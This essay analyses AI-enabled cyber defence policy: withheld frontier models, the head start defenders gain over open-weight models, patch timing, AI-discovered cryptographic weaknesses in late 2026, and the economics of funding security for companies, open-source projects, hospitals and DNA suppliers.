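Mythos Preview met the first premise, at least among publicly known models. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks. Anthropic gave only about 50 partners access to it. The company explained in May 2026 that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

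This head start depended on the first company to build such a capable model choosing to withhold it. Anthropic expected many other companies to develop equally capable models soon, and planned a general release once it had much stronger safeguards. Within eight months of withholding Mythos Preview, it had put newer models from its Fable 5 series on general sale.

Developers can keep some capabilities restricted after a general release. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers. Anthropic similarly lets approved security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards. This can preserve vetted defenders' advantage as long as the safeguards hold. But a defender without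 approval may discover these limits in the middle of an emergency, as Hugging Face did.

### How long the lead lasts

Safeguards on a company's service don't bind someone who runs an open-weight model, so defenders' lead over a determined attacker lasts only until such a model is good enough for the attack. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models took about three months on average to catch up with the leading models. It separately estimated that Chinese models lagged American ones by about seven months on average. An anonymous source in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, gave a more recent figure of 90 days for Chinese models, but was only citing "some estimates".

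All these figures measure general ability, so the lag in finding software flaws could be longer or shorter. Attackers also don't need to match the best model. About five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, the PaperCut attacker broke into hundreds of organizations with an open-weight model. Other attackers were already exploiting the flaws, so the attacker's agents did not have to find new ones.

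The National Academies conclude that controlled access to models, export controls on AI hardware and limits on distribution may gain time but are unlikely to last, because technology now spreads quickly around the world. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Their letter called this period "the defenders' window" (Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026)). Intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) also spoke of months rather than years, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Some signatories of the letter sell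 security products and gain from urgency, but their estimate is no more alarming than the intelligence agencies'.

### Whether fixes arrive in time

A lead of a few months can be plenty or far too little, depending on how long fixes take to reach users. Suppose defenders use a new model to find flaws at a steady rate throughout a lead of L days, and each fix is installed F days after the flaw is found. By the end of the lead, they have fixed only the flaws they found in the first L − F days, which is (L − F)/L of all the flaws they found.

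The table applies this formula to leads of 90 and 210 days. It includes two weeks to write each patch, which was Anthropic's average for serious flaws, plus the installation times from the earlier discussion of patching.

| User | Days to install | Total days | Closed within a 90-day lead | Closed within a 210-day lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic updates (assumed) | 1 | 15 | 83% | 93% |
| Median organization in Verizon's study | 43 | 57 | 37% | 73% |
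| Cobalt's healthcare clients | 244 | 258 | 0% | 0% |

These shares are optimistic because they leave out the time needed to check and report a flaw, and the flaws that nobody patches. The healthcare figure is also only a rough stand-in for installation time. Still, the differences between users are probably much larger than these errors.

Defenders can improve their chances by searching hardest for flaws early in their head start. If they found every flaw on the first day, the median organization could fix nearly all of them within 90 days. But maintainers can't handle reports that quickly.

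Each new model also renews the lead. As long as the best models stay some months ahead, defenders can always search for flaws with a tool that attackers don't yet have. The deadline for fixing each flaw is when attackers get the tool that found it. The renewed lead helps anyone who can fix flaws before it runs out, but a hospital that needs 258 days to fix one will still miss the deadline with each new model.

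For organizations that install patches slowly, the lead is shorter than it appears in the table. Attackers can learn about a flaw from the patch that fixes it, so the hospital's head start on that flaw ends when the patch is released, regardless of what open-weight models can do by then. A longer lead would help the median organization a lot, but the hospital would benefit more from software that someone else updates.

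The third premise holds well for repaired software, because a fixed flaw normally stays fixed. It holds less well for defenses that have to recognize attacks, such as intrusion monitors, DNA screening and deepfake detectors. These need new work when attackers improve, so defenders need a new head start each time.

### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

Cryptography keeps data secret and proves who sent it. It relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but, as far as anyone knows, extremely slow to solve without the right key. If somebody finds a faster way to solve one of them, every product that relies on it becomes weaker, and their owners may have to replace the algorithm.

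On December 2, 2026, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries of this general kind. According to the statement, quoted in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the discoveries affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also urged the owners of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer algorithms. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that these networks already faced a January 1 deadline. Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster switch the same day as the announcement.

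Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies had reported them to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are withholding the exact dates of discovery, their methods and the names of the affected algorithms. They have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

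VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies and the government had been talking privately since the summer. He says the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The replacement already exists. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published its first three post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand a future quantum computer. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the new weaknesses don't affect these standards, because the standards rely on different mathematics. So a defense that cryptographers built against quantum computers was ready more than two years before the new weaknesses became public. This is close to the goal of differential technology development, though it took some luck.

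Far fewer systems have made the switch than need to. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish their own migration several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. If they need until the end of June, the work will have taken almost seven months from their statement, even though they are rich companies with excellent engineers and know exactly what the problem is. A rival 90 days behind could have equally capable models by early March, although it would still have to make the same discoveries and pay for the computing. A late switch also can't protect messages that someone has already recorded to read later.

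Secrecy made it harder for other organizations to plan. Paoletto (2026) notes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA did not specify which systems were affected. The privacy and security expert Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that people without solid information panic, and that panic is an expensive way to make major upgrades. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, and to have NIST rather than the NSA speak for it publicly. The price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the first announcement.

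The companies' decision to withhold the details still seems right for now. Naming the algorithms would show attackers where to look, and owners can act on the advice to adopt the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. The case for secrecy would be weaker if no replacement existed, because owners would need the details to find some other protection. It also weakens as careful owners finish switching.

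Anthropic had made the opposite choice in July, when publication carried less risk. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

### Whether to slow the research

The NSA reportedly asked the companies to stop the research, a bigger step than delaying publication. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their AI cryptography research in response. One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. VandeHei also reports the request, but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause.

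The same two sources said the NSA is also considering rules for future work. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography research, the agency might see significant findings first, and commercial users might face limits on looking for weaknesses. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them, according to the version in Geo News. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government was right to decide how such sensitive work is done.

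The best reason for a pause is the risk of theft. Some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make its own progress on breaking encryption. The companies' security is probably not good enough to keep out a determined state, but during a pause they would produce no new results to steal.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, accepts careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products.) *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people should trust an algorithm only after it has survived serious attempts to break it. If legitimate researchers stop trying, weaknesses remain and defenders don't hear about them. She also doubts that anyone can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few AI companies,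 so adversaries could make similar discoveries anyway. Soghoian likewise says, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

That is probably true over several years, but a pause might still delay a trailing rival that relies partly on published or stolen work. However, the companies' own lead shrinks during the pause. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, which would be about two thirds of a 90-day lead.

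The timing strengthens Goldwasser's case. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote in July that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", the study of how to break codes. The world is now choosing and installing its next generation of cryptographic algorithms. Finding a flaw in a proposal such as HAWK now means some extra work for its designers, but finding it ten years after adoption could require another worldwide replacement.

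A pause on attacking the old algorithms may therefore be defensible while their users switch to new ones, but a pause on testing the new ones is much harder to defend because the whole plan depends on them. The sources describe a standstill in cryptography research generally, which suggests the companies have stopped some of the most useful work along with the most dangerous.

### Defenses that alarm rivals

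The NSA is the main US code-breaking agency, so if it sees findings first, it could use them to read other countries' messages as well as to protect American ones. The Course Correct objects more broadly that studies of war suggest that defensive technology can make conflict more likely and that its effect depends mostly on how states deal with one another.

Missile defense is the standard example. Suppose two rivals have 100 missiles each, and one builds a shield that can stop ten. The shield is almost useless against an attack with all 100. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 90 of the rival's missiles on the ground, the shield can stop the ten that remain. The rival therefore has a reason to build more missiles or to strike before it loses them. The United States and the Soviet Union limited such shields by treaty in 1972, partly because of this danger.

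A country that repairs its own networks while stockpiling unrepaired flaws in other countries' networks could alarm rivals in a similar way. The Course Correct argues that people worried about catastrophic risks put too much effort into defensive technology and too little into political institutions, which can maintain alliances, investigate dangers and deal with them before anyone attacks.

The objection is much weaker for defenses that also protect the rival. A repair to open-source software reaches users in Beijing as well as Washington, and anyone can adopt NIST's published standards. The objection also hardly applies to defenses against criminals and lone attackers, since patching a hospital's software doesn't start an arms race with them. The Course Correct accepts that some defensive acceleration is very promising, especially in biology, provided people pay attention to the political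 setting.

Defenders can also use technology and institutions together. NIST's standards came out of years of public competition among researchers from many countries, and coordinated disclosure works only because the people who find vulnerabilities and the people who maintain the software follow agreed rules. The objection is a good reason to share defenses widely, including with rivals where possible, but a much weaker reason for governments to stop building them.

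### Whom early access protects

Another objection is that a head start goes to the organizations that need it least. Anthropic's first partners were makers of major software and other large institutions, which had engineers who could use the model right away. A small hospital could not have done much with access even if Anthropic had offered it.

Anthropic answers that the partners' software is so widely used that repairing it reduces the risk to billions of other people. This is convincing for a browser such as Firefox, which normally updates itself. It is only partly true for software that a hospital has to update by hand, and it does not apply to the hospital's custom programs or unsupported devices.

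Giving many more defenders access would help, but would also make misuse more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each partner has a 1 percent chance of letting an attacker use its access during the head start. With 50 partners, the chance that at least one lets an attacker in is about 39 percent, and with 500 it is over 99 percent. This calculation overstates the danger somewhat, because a developer can close a misused account.

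It would probably be better to add partners who protect many others, such as companies that host software for hospitals, maintainers of widely used open-source code, and public agencies that can test and repair systems for small organizations. Ordinary hospitals would then benefit from the head start without running the model themselves. These partners would need enough staff to install the fixes as well as find the flaws, and early access to a model doesn't fund that staff.

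## Where markets pay for defense and where they do not

Someone has to pay for installing fixes, checking DNA orders and guarding model weights, and some of this work is well funded. The market research firm Gartner (2025) put worldwide spending on information security at $193 billion in 2024 and $213 billion in 2025. Its newer forecast, according to Software Strategies Blog, is $247.5 billion for 2026 and $276.1 billion for 2027. Open-source software gets far less. In March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that seven AI and cloud companies had together given $12.5 million to help secure it, which equals about 27 minutes of worldwide security spending at the rate forecast for 2026.

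The comparison doesn't prove that open source gets too little money, because one fix can protect millions of users cheaply and many companies also pay employees to work on it. Spending is too low when another dollar of defense would prevent more than a dollar of harm, but nobody with the money has a reason to spend it.

### Why buyers spend too little or too late

One reason markets do not pay for some defenses is that the losses fall on someone other than the person deciding whether to buy them, which economists call an externality. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, observe that systems are especially likely to fail when the person guarding them does not suffer the loss. They cite the economist Hal Varian's example of a computer owner who might pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping the hard disk, but not to stop one that uses the computer to attack Microsoft's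 website.

A security failure can cause large losses both for the company that was breached and for those that depend on it. In February 2024, criminals broke into Change Healthcare, which processes American medical claims, through a login that lacked two-factor authentication. The attack cost the company's owner, UnitedHealth, about $3 billion that year. Hospitals had no say in how Change Healthcare protected its logins, but in an American Hospital Association survey, 94 percent reported financial damage and 74 percent reported direct effects on patient care. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, says that such externalities can make it rational for companies to invest less in security than society would want.

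Shared tools have the opposite problem, because the benefits go to people who don't pay. Any company can use a repaired open-source program even if it didn't help repair it. Before the Heartbleed flaw became public in 2014, the OpenSSL project, whose software protected much of the web's traffic, received about $2,000 a year in donations. Within weeks of the disclosure, large technology companies had pledged almost $4 million over three years to OpenSSL and similar projects.

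Anderson and Moore describe a model by Varian in which the level of security depends on how people's efforts combine. If security depends on everyone's total effort, as in testing a shared program, whoever gains the most relative to their costs does the work and the others benefit without contributing. If it depends on the least careful participant, as when several hospitals share a records system, the one with the least to gain sets the level of security for all of them.

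Buyers also have trouble judging how secure a product is before they buy it. Anderson and Moore borrow an example from the economist George Akerlof, who imagined a town with 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart might offer the average, $1,500. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to about $1,000. Software buyers likewise have little reason to pay extra for security they can't verify, and the seller may not know how secure the product is either. AI makes this harder, since the National Academies find no widely accepted way to evaluate what AI can do in cybersecurity.

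A disaster can cost far more than the company that causes it is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a DNA supplier worth $50 million has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of filling an order that leads to a $1 trillion pandemic. The expected loss to the world is $100 million a year, but the owners' expected loss is only $5,000 a year because they can lose no more than their company.

Organizations also delay spending on defense when disasters are rare, because a year without an attack makes the current budget look sufficient. Even a warning may not change that. Murphy and Stone give the example of Equifax, a credit agency that lost records on about 148 million Americans to attackers in 2017. Years earlier, an internal audit had found eight problems with how Equifax installed patches. A direct competitor had also suffered a similarly large breach. Equifax still did not carry out the audit's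 recommendations in time.

### How much a firm should spend

In 2002 the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb proposed a simple model of how much a company should spend to protect a set of data. Let v be the chance of a breach without further spending, L the company's loss if one happens, and z the additional amount it spends. The remaining chance of a breach is S(z, v). The company wants to minimize its total cost:

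S(z, v) × L + z

A company should keep spending on security until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly a dollar. Gordon and Loeb assumed that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and that no amount of money removes the risk entirely. For two broad families of functions relating spending to the probability of a breach, they proved that the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the loss the company would expect without that spending.

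A company with a 20 percent chance of losing $2 million has an expected loss of $400,000, so its limit for security spending is about $147,000, though the best amount may be much lower. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) also points out that the best amount doesn't always rise with vulnerability, because it depends on how much each dollar reduces the risk. A hospital full of machines that nobody can update might sensibly spend less on them than on newer machines that are easier to protect.

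The 37 percent limit depends on the shape of the function S. Willemson's *On the Gordon & Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives functions that satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions but for which the best investment is close to 50 percent of the expected loss. With a slightly weaker assumption about smoothness, the figure can approach 100 percent. His examples come from threats that a fixed sum can eliminate. Suppose that in the previous example $400,000 would remove the whole risk and $200,000 would remove three quarters of it. If the remaining risk falls along a smooth curve between those points, the company does best by spending $200,000, which is half its expected loss. Proofs that rule out a whole class of software flaws might create cases like this, so companies shouldn't treat 37 percent as a law.

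The larger problem is whose loss goes into the formula. In the following invented example, a hospital has a 20 percent chance each year of a serious break-in. A break-in would cost the hospital $2 million, and it would cost patients, insurers and neighboring hospitals another $16 million. The first $100,000 of annual spending halves the risk, and $500,000 reduces it to a sixth. (The formula is v/(1 + z), with z in units of $100,000.)

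| Annual spending | Chance of a break-in | Hospital's expected loss | Everyone's expected loss | Hospital's total cost | Everyone's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | $400,000 | $3,600,000 | $400,000 | $3,600,000 |
| $100,000 | 10% | $200,000 | $1,800,000 | $300,000 | $1,900,000 |
| $500,000 | 3.3% | $67,000 | $600,000 | $567,000 | $1,100,000 |

The hospital minimizes its own costs by spending $100,000, but spending $500,000 would minimize the total cost to everyone. The additional $400,000 would prevent $1.2 million in expected losses, but only $133,000 of those losses would fall on the hospital. So even a well-informed and well-run hospital would spend only a fifth of what is best for everyone. Gordon, Loeb and their colleagues later extended the model to externalities, which changed the ceiling on spending to about 37 percent of everyone's expected loss. In this example,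 the ceiling rises from $147,000 to $1.3 million.

### Company networks and open-source code

Markets work best where a company buys protection against its own losses. A bank that loses money to thieves has a clear reason to buy security products, and sellers respond quickly to new worries. Gartner (2026) expects spending on securing AI systems to grow 68.7 percent to almost $4.8 billion in 2027, and to almost $7.7 billion in 2028.

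But spending is a poor measure of protection. Total security spending rose by about 10 percent in 2025, yet organizations in Verizon's study fully fixed a smaller share of urgent flaws than the year before. Buyers may be choosing products that don't help much, as the used-car example would suggest, though the number of urgent flaws also grew much faster than budgets.

Open-source maintainers repair code for companies that mostly don't pay them. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning that AI coding tools give maintainers more to review while many projects still lack reliable funding. In October 2026, after a mass outage of websites involving the programming language PHP, *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) put PHP's share of the web at nearly 70 percent.

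Donors have responded faster than they did before Heartbleed, but much of their support is not cash. Anthropic committed $4 million in donations and up to $100 million in usage credits for Project Glasswing, whose partners include some very rich companies. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* says $2.5 million of the donations went to two security programs at the foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Some of this may overlap with the $12.5 million announced in March. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, also in credits.

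Credits pay for an AI model's work, such as writing patches and checking reports, but not for a maintainer's salary. At an assumed $200,000 per engineer, the $12.5 million would employ about 60 people for a year. That many people would be useful if they worked on the most important projects, but the foundation says hundreds of thousands of projects need help.

Some newer programs do pay for the scarce labor. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* describes grants that began in May 2026 and place security engineers with open-source communities such as PHP, Rust and the Linux kernel, where they check reports and help write fixes. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. The companies that ran the search paid for the checking rather than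 leaving it to the volunteers who received the results.

### Schools and hospitals

Schools and hospitals pay for security out of budgets meant for teaching and treatment, and pupils and patients bear much of the loss from attacks. Schools, at least, want more security than they can fund. In January 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission chose participants for a three-year, $200 million program to help schools and libraries pay for cybersecurity. Applicants had asked for $3.7 billion.

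Hospitals and utilities sometimes turn down help even when the tools are cheap. Since DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge ended, several of its teams have offered their systems to infrastructure operators. Cybersecurity Dive reports that one of them, Theori, had signed fewer than five agreements. Some operators didn't understand how the tools would work on their networks, some believed their own staff were sufficient, and others couldn't get permission. Another team has done better by working with the US health department on medical devices, and says it has fixed many flaws together with hospitals and their suppliers. Grants for tools will therefore achieve little at many hospitals unless they also pay for someone to run them.

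### DNA suppliers, platforms and camera makers

DNA suppliers compete on price and speed, and careful screening doesn't improve the product for an honest customer. According to figures IFP cites, checking a customer by hand costs $14.04, which is trivial for a laboratory that spends $50,000 a year but would be 23 percent of a single $60 order. AI assistance reduces the cost to $1.18, or 2 percent of that order. Suppliers don't have much profit to spend on screening. Twist Bioscience, one of the largest, for example, lost about $78 million on revenue of about $377 million in its 2025 financial year.

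Lower costs make it easier for suppliers to screen but don't give them a reason to do it well. The new American purchasing rule gives a reason to suppliers that want federally funded customers. Nonprofits such as Sentinel Bio pay for some of the shared tools and standards.

Each company's incentive to invest in signed photographs depends on what other companies do. A camera maker gains little from signing pictures if platforms discard the signatures, and a platform gains little from displaying signatures if few pictures have them. Anderson and Moore describe the same difficulty with secure internet protocols. Two that did spread, SSH and IPsec, were useful to a single organization before anyone else adopted them. Signed pictures can likewise be useful to a single newspaper or insurer.

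Platforms may profit from deception. Reuters, citing internal documents, reported in November 2025 that Meta had projected earning about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and overly inclusive. Even if the true figure is much smaller, the people who lose money to such advertisements do not decide how much Meta spends on removing them.

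Businesses that fear losing money to a fake executive pay for protection, and investors are funding companies that sell it. In the spring of 2025, GetReal Security raised $17.5 million to detect deepfakes and Adaptive Security raised $43 million to protect companies from AI impersonation. Fakes also harm voters, students and private individuals, but they are not the main customers of either company.

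### Model weights and chips

AI developers have a strong commercial reason to guard their weights, which are expensive to produce. But a stolen model quickly loses its value to a rival. If open-weight models catch up in about three months, theft mostly deprives the developer of a lead it was about to lose anyway. The developer also doesn't pay for any harm the theft causes to outsiders. Developers will therefore probably pay for protection against ordinary thieves but hesitate over the cost of stopping the most capable states.

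This prediction is hard to check because developers don't generally publish what they spend on protecting model weights. In 2025, investors put $80 million into Irregular, which tests the security of AI models. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks that year, but note that most such risk management remains voluntary.

Chipmakers have even less at stake, since they have already been paid by the time a buyer sends a server on to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the controls on exports of every kind, and its budget was about $191 million in fiscal year 2025. The Southeast Asian firm in the indictment described earlier bought servers worth about 13 times that budget.

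| Domain | Who pays | Who benefits | Who bears most of the loss | How money has moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company networks | The company | The company, its customers and partners | Shared | Fast: $213 billion in 2025, about $248 billion in 2026 |
| Open-source code | Volunteers, some employers, donors | Nearly everyone who uses software | Users | Faster since 2026, but largely in credits |
| Schools and hospitals | Their own budgets, some grants | Pupils, patients, staff | Pupils and patients | Slowly: $200 million for $3.7 billion in requests |
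| DNA screening | Suppliers, some nonprofits | The whole population | The whole population | Slowly, with a federal purchasing rule now phasing in |
| Media provenance | Camera makers, platforms, publishers | Viewers and honest publishers | People whom fakes deceive or depict | Fast for corporate fraud, slowly for public feeds |
| Model weights | Developers | Developers and the public | Outsiders, if someone misuses a stolen model | Mostly undisclosed |
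| AI chip controls | Governments and exporters | Countries that want to keep a lead | The same countries | Slowly compared with chip sales |

### Making someone else bear the loss

Liability is the most direct remedy for an externality, because it makes whoever could have prevented a loss pay for it. Anderson and Moore compare how banks once handled disputed withdrawals from cash machines. American banks had to refund customers unless they could show the customer was cheating, while British banks could usually insist that their systems were secure and that the customer was mistaken or lying. The British banks nevertheless spent more on security and suffered more fraud, apparently because staff who knew complaints would be dismissed became careless. A later rule that made whoever had not adopted chips pay for counterfeit cards also had a clear effect.

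In both cases, a bank could measure the losses in money and trace them to a transaction. Liability works less well when nobody can tell which company's negligence caused the harm, or when the penalty is small. Equifax agreed to pay at least $380 million to compensate users, which is about $2.57 for each person whose records the attackers took. Liability also can't make the DNA supplier, a $50 million company, pay for a pandemic that does a trillion dollars of damage.

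From December 9, 2026, a European directive makes software companies liable for certain harm that defective products cause to individuals. It exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The exemption is sensible, since a volunteer facing a lawsuit would probably stop publishing code, but it leaves the companies that build products from the code responsible for it. The directive is too new to have produced evidence of its effects.

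Insurance could make companies pay for carelessness without a lawsuit. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017) quotes the US Department of Homeland Security's hope that insurers would offer more coverage to companies that take precautions and base premiums on how well they protect themselves. Many insurers began requiring two-factor authentication after heavy ransomware losses around 2020. But the market is still small. The insurer Munich Re estimated worldwide premiums at about $16 billion in 2025, roughly 8 percent of what organizations spent on security.

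Cyber insurance is harder to provide when many customers can suffer losses at once. Suppose that an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the attacks are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If one flaw in shared software exposes all the companies together, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then owe $1 billion at once. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve, so it charges more or excludes the worst cases. Since 2023, the Lloyd's of London market has required cyber policies to exclude the most severe attacks by states. AI agents that attack every user of a product within hours make simultaneous claims more likely.

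Insurance can also weaken the incentive it is meant to create. A company that has bought coverage loses less in an attack, and the insurer can't easily see whether it has become careless. Attackers may respond by moving from well-protected policyholders to uninsured companies. There is little evidence that insurance improves security overall.

### Rules and purchasing power

Minimum standards don't depend on anyone estimating a loss correctly. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme requires five basic controls, including prompt software updates, and the government says organizations with these controls make 92 percent fewer insurance claims. Some of that difference probably reflects the kind of organization that signs up. Only about 3 percent of British businesses reported following the scheme in 2025, so this voluntary standard has not reached most of the businesses that need it.

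Compulsory standards reach more organizations but can produce compliance without security. The retailer Target passed an audit against the payment-card industry's security standard in September 2013, about two months before thieves began taking 40 million card numbers from its systems. Certificates can also attract dishonest websites, which have more to gain from looking trustworthy. Anderson and Moore describe research by Benjamin Edelman, who found that about 3 percent of websites were malicious, compared with 8 percent of those certified by one large vendor, which evidently didn't check them well.

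Rules that require a result are harder to satisfy with paperwork alone than rules that require a policy. An inspector who asks whether a hospital installed urgent patches within two weeks learns more than one who asks whether it has a document about patching. But achieving results can be expensive. The US health department estimated that security rules it proposed in January 2025 would cost healthcare organizations and their partners about $9 billion in the first year. A small clinic can't spread such costs over many patients, and might have to cut care to pay them. Murphy and Stone cite healthcare research that found voluntary investment made before an attack was the strongest sign of good security. Organizations that invest voluntarily are probably better managed to begin with, so the finding is only weak evidence against rules.

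A large buyer can use its procurement spending to set a standard without regulating everyone. The American DNA policy works this way, and at least one German supplier improved its screening under the earlier version to keep American customers. The US Defense Department began writing a tiered security certification into its contracts in November 2025. It estimated that an outside assessment at the middle level would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years, including the paperwork that follows, and a larger company about $118,000. That expense may lead a contractor with $2 million in annual revenue to give up defense work, but it would be negligible for one with $2 billion. Procurement also has no effect on companies that never sell to the buyer.

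A large group of hospitals could address the problem of unpatched equipment at its source by buying only equipment whose maker promises to supply and install security updates for ten years. A single hospital has too little influence to demand that.

### Paying for the defense directly

A prize sponsor pays only for results and doesn't have to know in advance who will produce them. After the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA offered finalists up to $1.4 million more for finding and fixing flaws in important real-world software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw. That is cheap if even a few of the flaws were serious, though it leaves out the public money the teams had already used to build their systems.

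A prize can also attract bad submissions. Over about seven years, the curl project paid more than $100,000 for reports of 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. But AI made it easy to send plausible reports in the hope of a reward, and the share that proved genuine fell from over 15 percent to under 5 percent. The maintainers ended the payments at the end of January 2026. DARPA avoided much of this problem by admitting only seven teams, approving their proposals and following their work with maintainers.

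Subsidies suit work that benefits everyone and has no natural buyer. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, for example, is funding a study of how the Node.js project handles vulnerabilities. Many companies could use the results, but no single company would pay for the study. The OpenJS Foundation's *Sovereign Tech Agency Invests in OpenJS* says that researchers will classify flaws by risk and test whether developers can fix some of them in public, much as curl now does with less serious ones.

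Public funding for defense depends on politics. In September 2025, the US government stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which provides warnings and security services to local governments and schools, and the center began charging membership fees. The poorest members, who needed the free services most, are the most likely to leave. Grant conditions can also keep money from reaching its intended recipient. In October 2025, the Python Software Foundation withdrew its application for a US government grant because of restrictions on diversity programs. Three months later, Anthropic agreed to give the foundation $1.5 million over two years (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation*).

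Philanthropic funds can act that quickly because only a few people have to approve a grant. Alpha-Omega has made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million in about four years. Amazon credits it with helping to fix critical flaws in Node.js and in Python's package index, but Amazon is one of its donors and so not a neutral judge, and nobody knows how many of those flaws would have stayed open without the grants. The kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman said in the March announcement that "grant funding alone is not going to help" with the problem AI tools are causing, and that maintainers need active help with the reports they receive.

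Many of the donors also sell the AI models that produce those reports. Their gifts partly compensate maintainers for the work these models create, but the donors decide how much to give and whether to continue, and they can give credits that maintainers can spend only on more AI. A maintainer may have to review security reports for decades, and a two-year grant is a weak basis for hiring somebody to share the work.
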